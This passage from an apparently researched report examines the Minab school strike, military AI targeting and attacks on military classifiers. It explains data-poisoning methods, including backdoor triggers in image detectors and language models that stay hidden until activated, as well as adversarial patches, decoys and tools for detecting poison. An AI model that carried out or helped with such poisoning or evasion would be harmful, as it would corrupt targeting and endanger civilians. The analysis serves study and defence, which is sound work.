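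According to Albergotti, in an ordinary review military lawyers examine the standing target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images and search for changes. This software is the tool best suited to spotting a new wall, but it is used only after a person has noticed something odd. Nobody has established that a reviewer requested it for Minab.

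Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The business listings and public satellite images are important in judging what was feasible because they were easy to obtain and would have corrected the record. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for these jobs.

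### Two accounts of AI's part

US officials told The New York Times in March that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. They said that Claude, the language model then in the Maven Smart System, helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Albergotti's sources, among them former military officials, agreed. The compound was a fixed site that analysts had probably put on a list built over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

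The dates support this account. The school had its own walls and entrances by early 2016, and Project Maven began in 2017. If the entry was wrong from the time of the conversion, the error predates Maven. Any software that later used the database would have received "IRGC facility" as a fact.

In the other account, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that nobody caught the error because of a combination of outdated intelligence, an accelerated targeting process, cuts to civilian-protection staff and excessive reliance on AI. According to Shrivastav's summary, Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) presents similar points as findings of the Pentagon's investigators, though their report is still unpublished.

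Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the cuts at 90% of the teams that work to limit civilian harm, whose members help check targets and draw up no-strike lists. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to implement its policy on civilian harm, according to ScheerPost (2026).

Meanwhile, the number of targets rose. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, which uses Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If a careful review of one target takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, and about 21 people would have to work without a break to finish in 24 hours. Software can add targets in seconds, but each careful review takes just as long unless the reviewers let software do part of the checking.

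The two accounts address different questions, and both can be right. *27 Years Later* doubts that AI was to blame, but accepts that Maven and Claude may have made the rush to a thousand targets possible. It also accepts that the software may have pulled recommendations from a database of already validated targets. In that case, Maven would have presented planners with an error that humans had already made.

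The evidence for the first account is better. Publicly available satellite images show when the building changed, while the claim about reliance on AI rests on anonymous officials. Those officials may know the inquiry well, but the public does not know how long anyone spent on the Minab entry, what Maven displayed beside it, or whether one of the staff who lost their jobs would have reviewed it. Military officials also have a reason to blame software rather than people, and suppliers have the opposite incentive. Logs showing who opened the entry, when, and what they saw would be more useful than further interviews in settling the matter.

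CENTCOM has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would probably have worked in Minab, where public sources showed the school. It would help less where commercial maps are poor, and a person would still have to act on the mismatch. According to CNN, officials had already ignored alerts in February.

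### The unpublished investigation

The White House said in March that the Pentagon would release its full investigation report, according to Dawn's *US Department of War will release full investigation into Minab school killing* (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

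In July, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a US official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site of the school. That month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Kaine asked for answers by 14 August to questions including why the school stayed on the list and what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target.

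Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect the release of the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) gives the same account. There was still no sign of publication in early December.

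### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a related mistake 27 years earlier. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the CIA director, gave the official explanation to the House intelligence committee that July, but China's government did not accept it.

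The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 metres away. A CIA officer had its street address but no coordinates, so the officer estimated its position from building numbers on other streets and wrongly placed it at the embassy. Tenet called the method wholly unsuitable for precision bombing.

Checking the databases should have exposed the mistake, but the intelligence and military databases that reviewers consulted still showed the embassy at its old site, three years after China had moved it in 1996. US diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases. Tenet also described an intelligence officer who doubted the target and raised the matter informally, without stopping the strike. As with the analyst's note on Minab, a doubt raised within the government did not lead to a change in the target file.

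In Belgrade, planners attached the right description of their target to the wrong building. Correct coordinates would have saved the embassy, and the outdated record was the one meant to protect it. In Minab, on the present evidence, planners had the right location but an old description of it, so correct coordinates did not protect the school.

Although NATO was running the campaign, allies had little chance to catch the error. The reviews that Tenet described took place in US agencies and commands, and the United States tasked its B-2s through national channels separate from NATO's. That October, Defence Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton told the Senate that parallel US and NATO command structures had complicated planning. An allied officer with access to the target file could have checked it against their own foreign ministry's list of embassies, but this would not have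 exposed the error if the ally had copied that list from the American databases.

No public evidence suggests that an adversary corrupted the records in either case, so neither is an example of data poisoning. The reported source of the Minab error is the DIA's own data, and data shared between allies is not known to have contributed. Israel says that it neither conducted nor vetted the strike, according to Newser. Its military had earlier told reporters that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

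## Deliberate poisoning of training data and how it is detected

An adversary could deliberately cause errors like those in Minab and Belgrade by corrupting a classifier's training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts such attacks by what the attacker changes. Label flipping changes only the labels, clean-label poisoning changes only the images, and most backdoor attacks change both. The attacker makes these changes before training, and the trained model then has the fault wherever it is deployed.

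### How poisoned examples move the boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it assigns to one category from those it assigns to another. The classifier learns this boundary from its training data, so an attacker who can alter that data can move the boundary.

Label flipping is the simplest method. Suppose 100 training images of launchers look so alike that the model can't tell them apart. If all 100 are labelled "launcher", training pushes the launcher score towards 1. If an attacker changes 30 of the labels to "truck", training pushes the score towards 0.70, the share of images still labelled "launcher", because that score gives the smallest average error. The model starts calling these launchers trucks only when more than half the labels are wrong. But the attack can succeed with fewer wrong labels if the operator's screen shows only objects that score at least 0.8,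 because a launcher that scores 0.70 no longer appears.

Flipped labels do less harm when an attacker scatters them at random, because correct labels outnumber them everywhere. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. One simple model's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, while the accuracy of a model that combines the votes of 100 decision trees fell by less than one percentage point.

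An attacker does more damage by concentrating the flipped labels on one kind of image. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training images show launchers in snow and that these 20 look alike. Changing 11 of their labels, or 1.1% of the dataset, is enough for the wrong labels to outnumber the correct ones. The rare conditions that already cause accidental errors are therefore also the ones an attacker can corrupt by changing the fewest labels. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which flipping a small, well-chosen set of labels did far more damage than flipping labels at random.

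Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. Before a network scores the categories, it converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. The attacker slightly alters some pictures of trucks so that their features resemble those of one launcher image, the target. Because these pictures are labelled "truck", training on them shifts the boundary between the two categories so that the network also classifies the target as a truck. The altered pictures still look like trucks, so a person checking the labels would find them correct.

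In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs of everyday objects, of which 500 were poisoned. The most effective method made the model misclassify the target in 95% to 100% of trials, and the least effective in 15% to 35%. The poisoned models still classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly. In these tests the attacker knew the exact target image in advance, which would be harder to arrange for a launcher that a drone might film from any angle.

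In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and usually gives them a label of the attacker's choice. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against these labels. In the example of the 100 similar images, correct labels competed with wrong ones, but here the attacker supplies every label for images with the trigger, however large the rest of the dataset is. The model's boundary between classes of ordinary images can stay almost where it was.

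Khan and Abusaqer also tested this attack. They stamped a trigger, a white 3-by-3-pixel square, on between 5% and 20% of the training pictures and relabelled those pictures with one chosen category. For pictures of digits and clothing, the models then assigned between 97% and 100% of those with the trigger to the attacker's category (the attack success rate), even when only 400 training pictures were poisoned, the lowest number tested. Accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by at most 3.3 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning. The study used simple models and tiny pictures, and a drone image of a vehicle in a wood is a much harder case.

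### The attacker's optimisation problem

Many poisoning attacks amount to a two-level optimisation. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples, and the defender then trains a model on the clean and poisoned examples together. The attacker wants the examples that will make the defender's own training produce the desired mistake:

choose *P* to minimise *A*(*ŵ*(*P*)), where *ŵ*(*P*) is the *w* that minimises *L*(*w*; *D* + *P*)

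Here *D* is the clean training data, *P* the poisoned examples, *w* the model's weights, *L* the average training error and *ŵ*(*P*) the weights the defender ends up with. *A* measures how far the resulting model is from doing what the attacker wants, such as labelling a certain launcher "truck". The attacker can include a penalty in *A* for any loss of ordinary accuracy, which makes the attack harder to notice. *P* is usually also limited in size or in how visibly its examples differ from normal ones.

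An exact solution is rarely practical, because testing each candidate *P* would mean training a new model. The attacker also seldom knows *D* or the design of the defender's model and has to practise on a substitute, so an attack that does well there may not work as well on the real target. Khan and Abusaqer cite earlier benchmarks in which attack success varied widely with the model design, the dataset and the training procedure. Keeping these details secret therefore gives a defender some protection. It gives less protection against crude backdoors, since stamping a white square on a picture requires no optimisation or knowledge of the model.

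### Routes into the training data

Armed forces rarely produce all their own training data. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, notes that developing military detectors without public datasets or pretrained models is very slow and sometimes impossible.

Public datasets are often too large for anyone to inspect in full. Han and colleagues describe a demonstration involving LAION-400M, an index of images on the web. An adversary could have controlled 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired web domains that the index still pointed to. Signing a dataset would help reveal changes made after the signature, but not poison already in the data.

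A pretrained model is harder to check, because the fault is already in its weights and the recipient may never see the original data. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) compares its list of attacks with MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI that has separate entries for publishing poisoned datasets and poisoned models.

An adversary could also poison data through outside labelling. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often obtain training examples from contractors, whom the adversary might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of altering web data.

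An enemy can also stage scenes for cameras that it expects to be watching, for example by fixing a printed pattern to its vehicles. If annotators correctly label a marked truck "truck", the model may still learn to associate the pattern with trucks. To get a false label into the data, the enemy must also fool the annotators, perhaps with a decoy that they mistake for a real launcher. Staged scenes matter most when developers regularly retrain a model on footage from operations. In a coalition, poisoned data from one ally may also reach a model that the others share.

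### The TNO experiment

Few researchers have tested poisoning on images of military vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images from public sources, with 2,438 marked objects in three categories: civilian car, military truck and military tank. They fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the more recent YOLOv10, on clean and poisoned versions of these images.

Their attack was a modified version of BadDet, a published backdoor method for detectors. They blended a small, colourful square patch into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". After training, they tested each detector on images with and without the patch. If the backdoor worked, the detector would label a tank or car as a "military truck" whenever the patch was present.

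The table shows results for nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The F1 score combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 score on unmarked images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2% | |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4% to 86.0% | 17.3% to 28.9% |
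| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0% to 75.1% | 35.0% to 52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9% | |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9% to 92.2% | 5.2% to 10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9% to 86.1% | 17.3% to 39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6% to 76.7% | 37.1% to 49.5% |

With 30% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 39.4% of the time. That figure was an outlier, as the next-best patch size for the same detector reached 24.0%. With 40% poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 52.2% of the time, but that detector's F1 score on unmarked images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. Any routine test on correctly labelled images would reveal that drop. With 20% poisoned, the damage was less obvious, but the attack rarely worked.

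The patch may also have contributed little. The poisoned detectors often misclassified images as military trucks about as frequently without the patch as with it, and sometimes more frequently. They had apparently learned from the false labels to classify tanks and cars as trucks whether or not the patch was present, so the attempted backdoor behaved largely like label flipping.

The original BadDet paper reported more success with YOLOv3 on two large collections of everyday photographs, reaching 48.5% on one and 75.7% on the other with 30% of the images poisoned. The TNO collection is only a rough guide to how a drone's detector would behave, because it is small, its objects are mostly large in the frame, and most of its pictures were taken from ground level. The researchers also added the patches digitally, so it is unclear whether a printed patch on a real vehicle would have the same effect.

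Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable, but that poisoning attacks on detectors are still underdeveloped. They worry more that someone could adapt subtle clean-label methods to detectors. These methods need fewer poisoned images, but researchers have so far developed them mainly for models that classify a whole image.

### Why 250 documents can poison a language model

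Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, reached a more worrying result for language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

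The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Using percentages accounts for much of the contrast between these figures and the 20% to 40% in the TNO study, which makes military detectors look far harder to poison. The whole TNO collection had 1,456 images, so 20% of its training images was at most 291 and 40% was at most 582. Both studies used roughly the same number of poisoned examples, but TNO had very little clean data to mix them with.

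The outcomes were still very different, probably partly because the triggers differed. In the language models, the trigger was an exact phrase followed directly by the gibberish. In the TNO images, it was a semi-transparent patch in a corner, often some distance from the vehicle whose label it was meant to change, so the detector had to learn to connect the two.

The small amount of clean data probably also made the backdoor harder to learn. When 30% of the images have false labels, a detector can reduce its training error by classifying more tanks as trucks, whether or not they carry the patch. In a collection 100 times larger, the same few hundred images would be well under 1% of the total. Classifying more tanks as trucks would then cause many more errors than it removed, and the patch would be the best predictor of a false label. More clean data might therefore make a backdoor more precise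 and harder to notice. Testing this hypothesis would require keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while adding many more clean ones, and public collections of military images are too small for that.

Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, in which 400 stamped pictures produced a nearly perfect backdoor, shows that small numbers of poisoned examples can corrupt image classifiers too. But the language-model result doesn't prove that 250 pictures would corrupt a military detector. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage, but those tests also used text.

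### Screening images before training

A defender can look for poison in the data before training or in the behaviour of the finished model. Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect, a tool that screens training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs ordinary scenes well but strange patches badly.

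AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error at every pixel and averages it over each square of 25 by 25 pixels. It then compares the highest average error in the image with those from a reference set of clean images, and flags the image if the error is unusual enough. For the military collection, the reference set had only 99 images, few enough for people to check by hand.

The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. PaDiM, a tool developed to spot defects in factory products, scored only 0.538 on the military images. It was designed for pictures that look nearly the same, and photographs of vehicles vary much more.

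AutoDetect has a serious weakness with small patches. On one of the everyday collections, its AUROC fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide, which is about what guessing would achieve. Measuring the error over smaller squares raised the AUROC for the 10-pixel patch to only 0.632. In Liezenga and colleagues' own attacks, that patch had the highest success rate at 30% poisoning, which is a reason for caution about their view that such small patches are unlikely to affect a model enough to matter.

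The tool also can't detect a false label on an unaltered photograph, because it examines only the pixels. The team doesn't expect it to work well against poisoning without a patch.

### Why most alarms would be false

Half the images in the AutoDetect tests were poisoned, because each image appeared once with a patch and once without. The proportion in a real dataset would probably be far lower. This would not change the AUROC, but it would reduce the share of alarms that are correct.

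Suppose that 100 images in a collection of 100,000 are poisoned, and that a screening tool catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean images.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean images | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 flagged images, 90, or 1.8%, are poisoned. As with the false launcher alarms, the share is low because the tool is looking for something rare. If half the images in the collection were poisoned, about 95% of the tool's flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct with so few poisoned images, the tool would have to flag fewer than one clean image in 1,000.

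Analysts could inspect the flagged images. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 42 hours, which is manageable for an important dataset. Inspection would probably catch a colourful patch but would be much less effective against clean-label poisoning. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images poisoned this way. At that rate, inspectors would recognise at most about 13 of the 90 poisoned images and return the rest to the training set.

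Discarding everything that the tool flags would avoid this problem but would also remove 5% of the clean images. That may be acceptable when images are plentiful. But a tool that looks for unusual pictures may be more likely to flag a rare vehicle or an unfamiliar background, so automatic removal could widen existing gaps in the dataset.

Ten poisoned images would remain in either case. A backdoor that needs hundreds of examples would probably fail with ten, but an attack on a rare category might still succeed. In the earlier example of launchers in snow, 11 false labels were enough.

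As with two launcher classifiers, a second tool helps most if its errors are independent of the first tool's. If it also had the same error rates, 81 poisoned images and about 250 clean ones would be flagged by both, so about a quarter of those flagged twice would be poisoned. Two tools that flag images just for being unusual would do less well.

### Using confirmed examples to find the rest

Screening becomes easier once someone has confirmed a few poisoned images. SAGE, the tool developed by Han and colleagues, starts from a small set of images that experts have verified. In the main tests, this set contained 22 images, of which 20 were clean (two from each of ten categories) and two were poisoned.

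A separately trained network converts every image into features. SAGE then compares each remaining training image with the 22 verified ones and scores it by averaging their values, 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean, with more weight given to closer matches. It removes any image that scores 0.5 or higher.

On the collection of 50,000 photographs, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 clean-label poisons in every setting where the attack used no trigger. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which roughly 35% to 51% were clean. The attacks' success rate fell to 5% or less. In the hardest of these tests, EPIC, an older method that uses no verified examples, discarded about 40% of the training set but found fewer than 100 of the poisons.

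SAGE did less well on a more varied collection with 200 categories, where it found about half of the 250 poisons, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Against backdoors, SAGE lowered the success rate from 90–94% to 13–46%, but a backdoor that works 46% of the time would still be a serious fault in a targeting system.

These figures also depend on how common the poison is. In the first collection, 1% of the images were poisoned, and SAGE wrongly removed between about 0.6% and 1% of the clean ones. If it caught 97% of the poison and wrongly removed 0.7% of the clean images in the earlier example of 100 poisoned images in 100,000, only about one in eight of the removed images would be poisoned, though that is still much better than 1.8%.

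The main obstacle is finding the first two poisoned images. An investigation after a known attack might supply them, but a defender who only suspects a dataset has nothing to compare it with. Many other defences rely on a reference set that is supposed to be clean, and they can fail if it isn't. Han and colleagues cite one tool that did worse than guessing after a single poisoned image got into its reference set of 100. Checking the reference images carefully therefore matters as much as choosing the tool.

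### Testing the finished model

An ally that receives a trained model may not receive its training data, in which case it can test only the model. Ordinary accuracy tests are weak evidence that a model is clean, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an example with language models that turn written requests into computer commands. After the later stages of training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's output on one set of ordinary requests. They also performed as well as clean models.

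Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but it is an unreliable remedy. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor faded slowly as clean training continued. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they could not establish why.

Some scanners look for unusual behaviour instead. TRACE changes the background of an image and checks how much the detector's answer changes. If the answer stays the same against very different backgrounds, a patch may be controlling it. In results that Liezenga and colleagues compare with their own, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.939 with one type of detector and 0.774 with another on the same photographs. A buyer would therefore need results for the type of detector they are buying. TRACE also needs an image that contains the trigger, so it can raise an alarm when a marked vehicle appears but can't show in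 advance that a model has no backdoor.

Other scanners, of which Neural Cleanse is the best known, search the model for a pattern that would act as a trigger. According to Zhao and colleagues, attackers can evade Neural Cleanse with triggers that change from one image to the next. INSS, an Israeli institute for security studies, concludes that model audits are expensive and may miss small distortions, and that methods for removing poison after training are still immature. A clean scan gives some reassurance that the model has no trigger of a known kind, but it can't rule out unknown kinds.

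### Has anyone poisoned a military system?

No one has publicly confirmed the poisoning of a fielded military AI system. In a 2026 opinion article for Breaking Defense, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. INSS describes poisoning as a practical threat, but its four main cases are all civilian, including Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, and research on a medical dosing model.

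The case closest to military use is the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that has published millions of pieces of propaganda online. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found its material in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train language models. According to Breaking Defense, one major open-weight model reproduced some of this material almost word for word. Such material could distort a language model's summary of a conflict, but it would not cause a vehicle classifier to mistake a launcher for a truck. Its presence in the archive also does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

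The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A backdoor may stay inactive until a war, and a military that found one would have good reasons to keep it secret. The public record gives no basis for estimating how common such attacks are.

### Poisoning as a weapon of states

China's armed forces appear to be preparing for this kind of attack, though their training is not evidence that one has succeeded. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese troops train for "counter-AI warfare", which includes feeding poisoned data to an opponent's systems and altering how vehicles look to cameras and radar. Commanders also practise recognising when their own machines are wrong.

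Some American military lawyers want the United States to do the same. Major Aaron Conti argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) for poisoning the AI of adversaries such as China and Russia through covert action, which would require the president's approval and notice to Congress. The article appeared in Articles of War, which is published by a law institute at the US Military Academy. Conti expects that the adversary's systems would make more mistakes and that its commanders might lose trust in them and return to slower methods.

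Conti concedes that poisoning would make misidentification more likely but could not guarantee it. That is a serious limitation for a planner, who can't easily check whether the poisoned data reached the final model or whether later training weakened its effect. Conti also acknowledges that adversaries could retaliate in kind, and that the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data.

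The law on such operations in peacetime is unsettled. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider Chinese data as a possible target in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, which summarises a 2024 book chapter. They think poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force under the UN Charter, but that it might break the rule against intervention if it were meant to coerce China in matters China is entitled to decide for itself. They stress that they are not advocating such operations, only arguing that international law would not forbid all of them.

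Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the law of war can deal with poisoning once fighting has started, but that states would do most of it earlier, when that law does not yet apply. White suggests drawing on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes basic humanitarian principles in cases no specific rule covers. Many lawyers think the clause, too, applies only in armed conflict, and White accepts that it would not supply detailed rules.

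The disagreement is largely about whether an attacker can control the effects of poisoning. Conti wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. White replies, in effect, that poisoned data rarely stays in one military system, because civilian and military developers reuse the same datasets. Bresnick and Probasco likewise warn that corrupting data as a military strategy could profoundly affect civilian users of data.

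Experiments differ on how precisely an attacker can control a backdoor's effects. The best laboratory backdoors have almost no effect on inputs without the trigger. The TNO attack, the only one of these experiments to use military vehicles, was much less precise, and its poisoned detectors also mistook cars or tanks without the trigger for military trucks. If an army used such a detector to choose targets, the state that poisoned it could have made attacks on civilian cars more likely.

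## False sensor data during operations

An adversary can deceive a sound classifier without reaching its training data or planting a backdoor trigger. Decoys, such as inflatable launchers, give its sensors something false to record. Spoofing, a related method, feeds a false signal to a sensor or receiver while the system is in use.

A second sensor can expose the deception if it measures something that the adversary has not also faked.

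| Method | What the sensor records | What the classifier infers | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable tank | The shape of a tank | Tank | Thermal camera, closer view |
| Camouflage | A partly covered vehicle | A similar type, or nothing | Radar, thermal camera |
| Printed pattern | A vehicle with a pattern on it | Wrong category, or nothing | Radar, laser rangefinder |
| False satellite-navigation signal | A good image with a wrong position | Right category, wrong place | Motion sensors, landmarks |
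| False ship-tracking message | A false name, type or position | Wrong type of ship | Coastal radar, satellite image |
| Jamming | Noise or nothing | Nothing, as if the area were empty | A sensor that doesn't need the jammed signal |
| Tampering with the data link | A true image that never reaches the model | Whatever the altered image shows | A second drone on another link |

### Decoys and camouflage

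Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable tanks. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys* relays a Forbes report about a Ukrainian drone that investigated what looked like a group of Russian T-72s. They were convincing from a distance, but up close they had rounded corners and lacked detail. A thermal camera might also have found no engine heat, although a real tank left standing overnight is also cold, and a decoy can carry a heater.

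Russian drones have struck Ukrainian decoys. A Lancet destroyed an imitation Leopard 2A4 tank in Donetsk Oblast in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's decoy tanks trick Russian forces*. SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* reports that a BM-35 hit a full-scale F-16 model on 26 January 2026 at Kanatove airfield, about 200 kilometres from the front. Human operators may have chosen both targets, so neither strike is evidence about a classifier's accuracy.

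A decoy only has to return the right echo to fool radar. Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys* describes unarmed Russian drones, some stuffed with rags or foam, that look the same as armed ones on radar. A Ukrainian electronics expert estimated that they made up more than half of the drones launched at Ukraine. At that rate, a radar classifier that labelled every drone "armed" would be wrong more often than right. Raising the classifier's threshold wouldn't help, because decoys and armed drones would get the same scores. A second radar of the same type would record the same echo, so defenders would need a sensor that detects some other difference.

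The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that weapons with automatic threat recognition increase the need for medium-quality decoys. Such a decoy has to score above the software's threshold, which may be easier than fooling an analyst who has time to look closely. Forces News reports that drones have made decoys easier to spot, but that even known decoys create doubt, especially after someone moves them. A crew that has recognised several inflatable tanks as fakes may hesitate over a real one.

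Camouflage is meant to hide a vehicle, but it doesn't always do so. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against more than one kind of sensor. The photographs were mostly taken close up and from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. The difficulty was telling similar types apart, since six had the same basic barrel, turret, hull and tracks. In such pictures, a classifier is more likely to call a self-propelled howitzer a tank than to miss it. At a drone's distance, the same netting might hide the vehicle altogether.

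### Patterns made to mislead image models

A printed pattern can change a model's answer without resembling a vehicle or hiding one. Its designer uses a computer to adjust the colours until the score for the real object falls. Since a camera may see the pattern from many angles, the designer usually averages over simulated views:

choose *q* to minimise the average of *s*(*v*, *q*) over all simulated views *v*

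Here *q* is the pattern and *s* is the model's score for the real object in view *v*. The method finds a pattern that works on average against one model in the simulated views. The pattern may not work against a different model or in a view outside the simulation.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested umbrellas printed with a pattern against drones that follow a person automatically. The drone draws a box around the person and flies to keep the box the same size. The pattern makes the tracking model lock onto a small part of the umbrella, so the box shrinks and the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the box shrinks to a fraction *r* of its proper size, the drone moves from distance *d* to about *r* × *d*. For example, if the box halves, a drone following at 12 metres closes to about 6.

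The researchers flew each of three commercial drones ten times, without knowing how its tracking software worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Outcome | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m | 60% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 6 m | 30% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed | 60% |
| HoverAir | About 2 m | Crashed | 80% |

Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones, and the Mini 4 Pro never crashed. In separate tests, the two most advanced designs succeeded every time, but the researchers had full knowledge of the tracking models and a person carried the drone by hand. As with poisoning, keeping a model's details secret seems to give some protection, but not enough to rely on.

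FlyTrap disrupts tracking without changing the object's category, but it shows why the choice of second check matters. PercepGuard, a defence that examines how the bounding box moves over ten frames, raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the original patterns, but in only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues redesigned them to produce plausible movement. PercepGuard relied on the same camera that was under attack. A laser rangefinder would measure the distance to the person directly, and a printed umbrella can't easily alter that measurement.

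Tests on vehicles seen from above are closer to the military case. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du and colleagues filmed cars from a building 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), Woo and Lee compare computer simulations with field results that they credit to that study. In simulation, strips laid around a car reduced the detector's score by 86%, and a pattern on the roof reduced it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better. In the street scene, it reduced the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 57% in one case and 25% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern moves with the car and stays visible, whereas small errors in placement or viewing angle make the strips less effective.

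In their simulations, the detector's average precision was 56% on unmarked cars, 20% on cars with a random roof pattern, used as a control, and 6% on cars with the optimised pattern. Much of the loss therefore came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar, as ordinary camouflage does, rather than from optimising the pattern.

### Why many patterns fail outdoors

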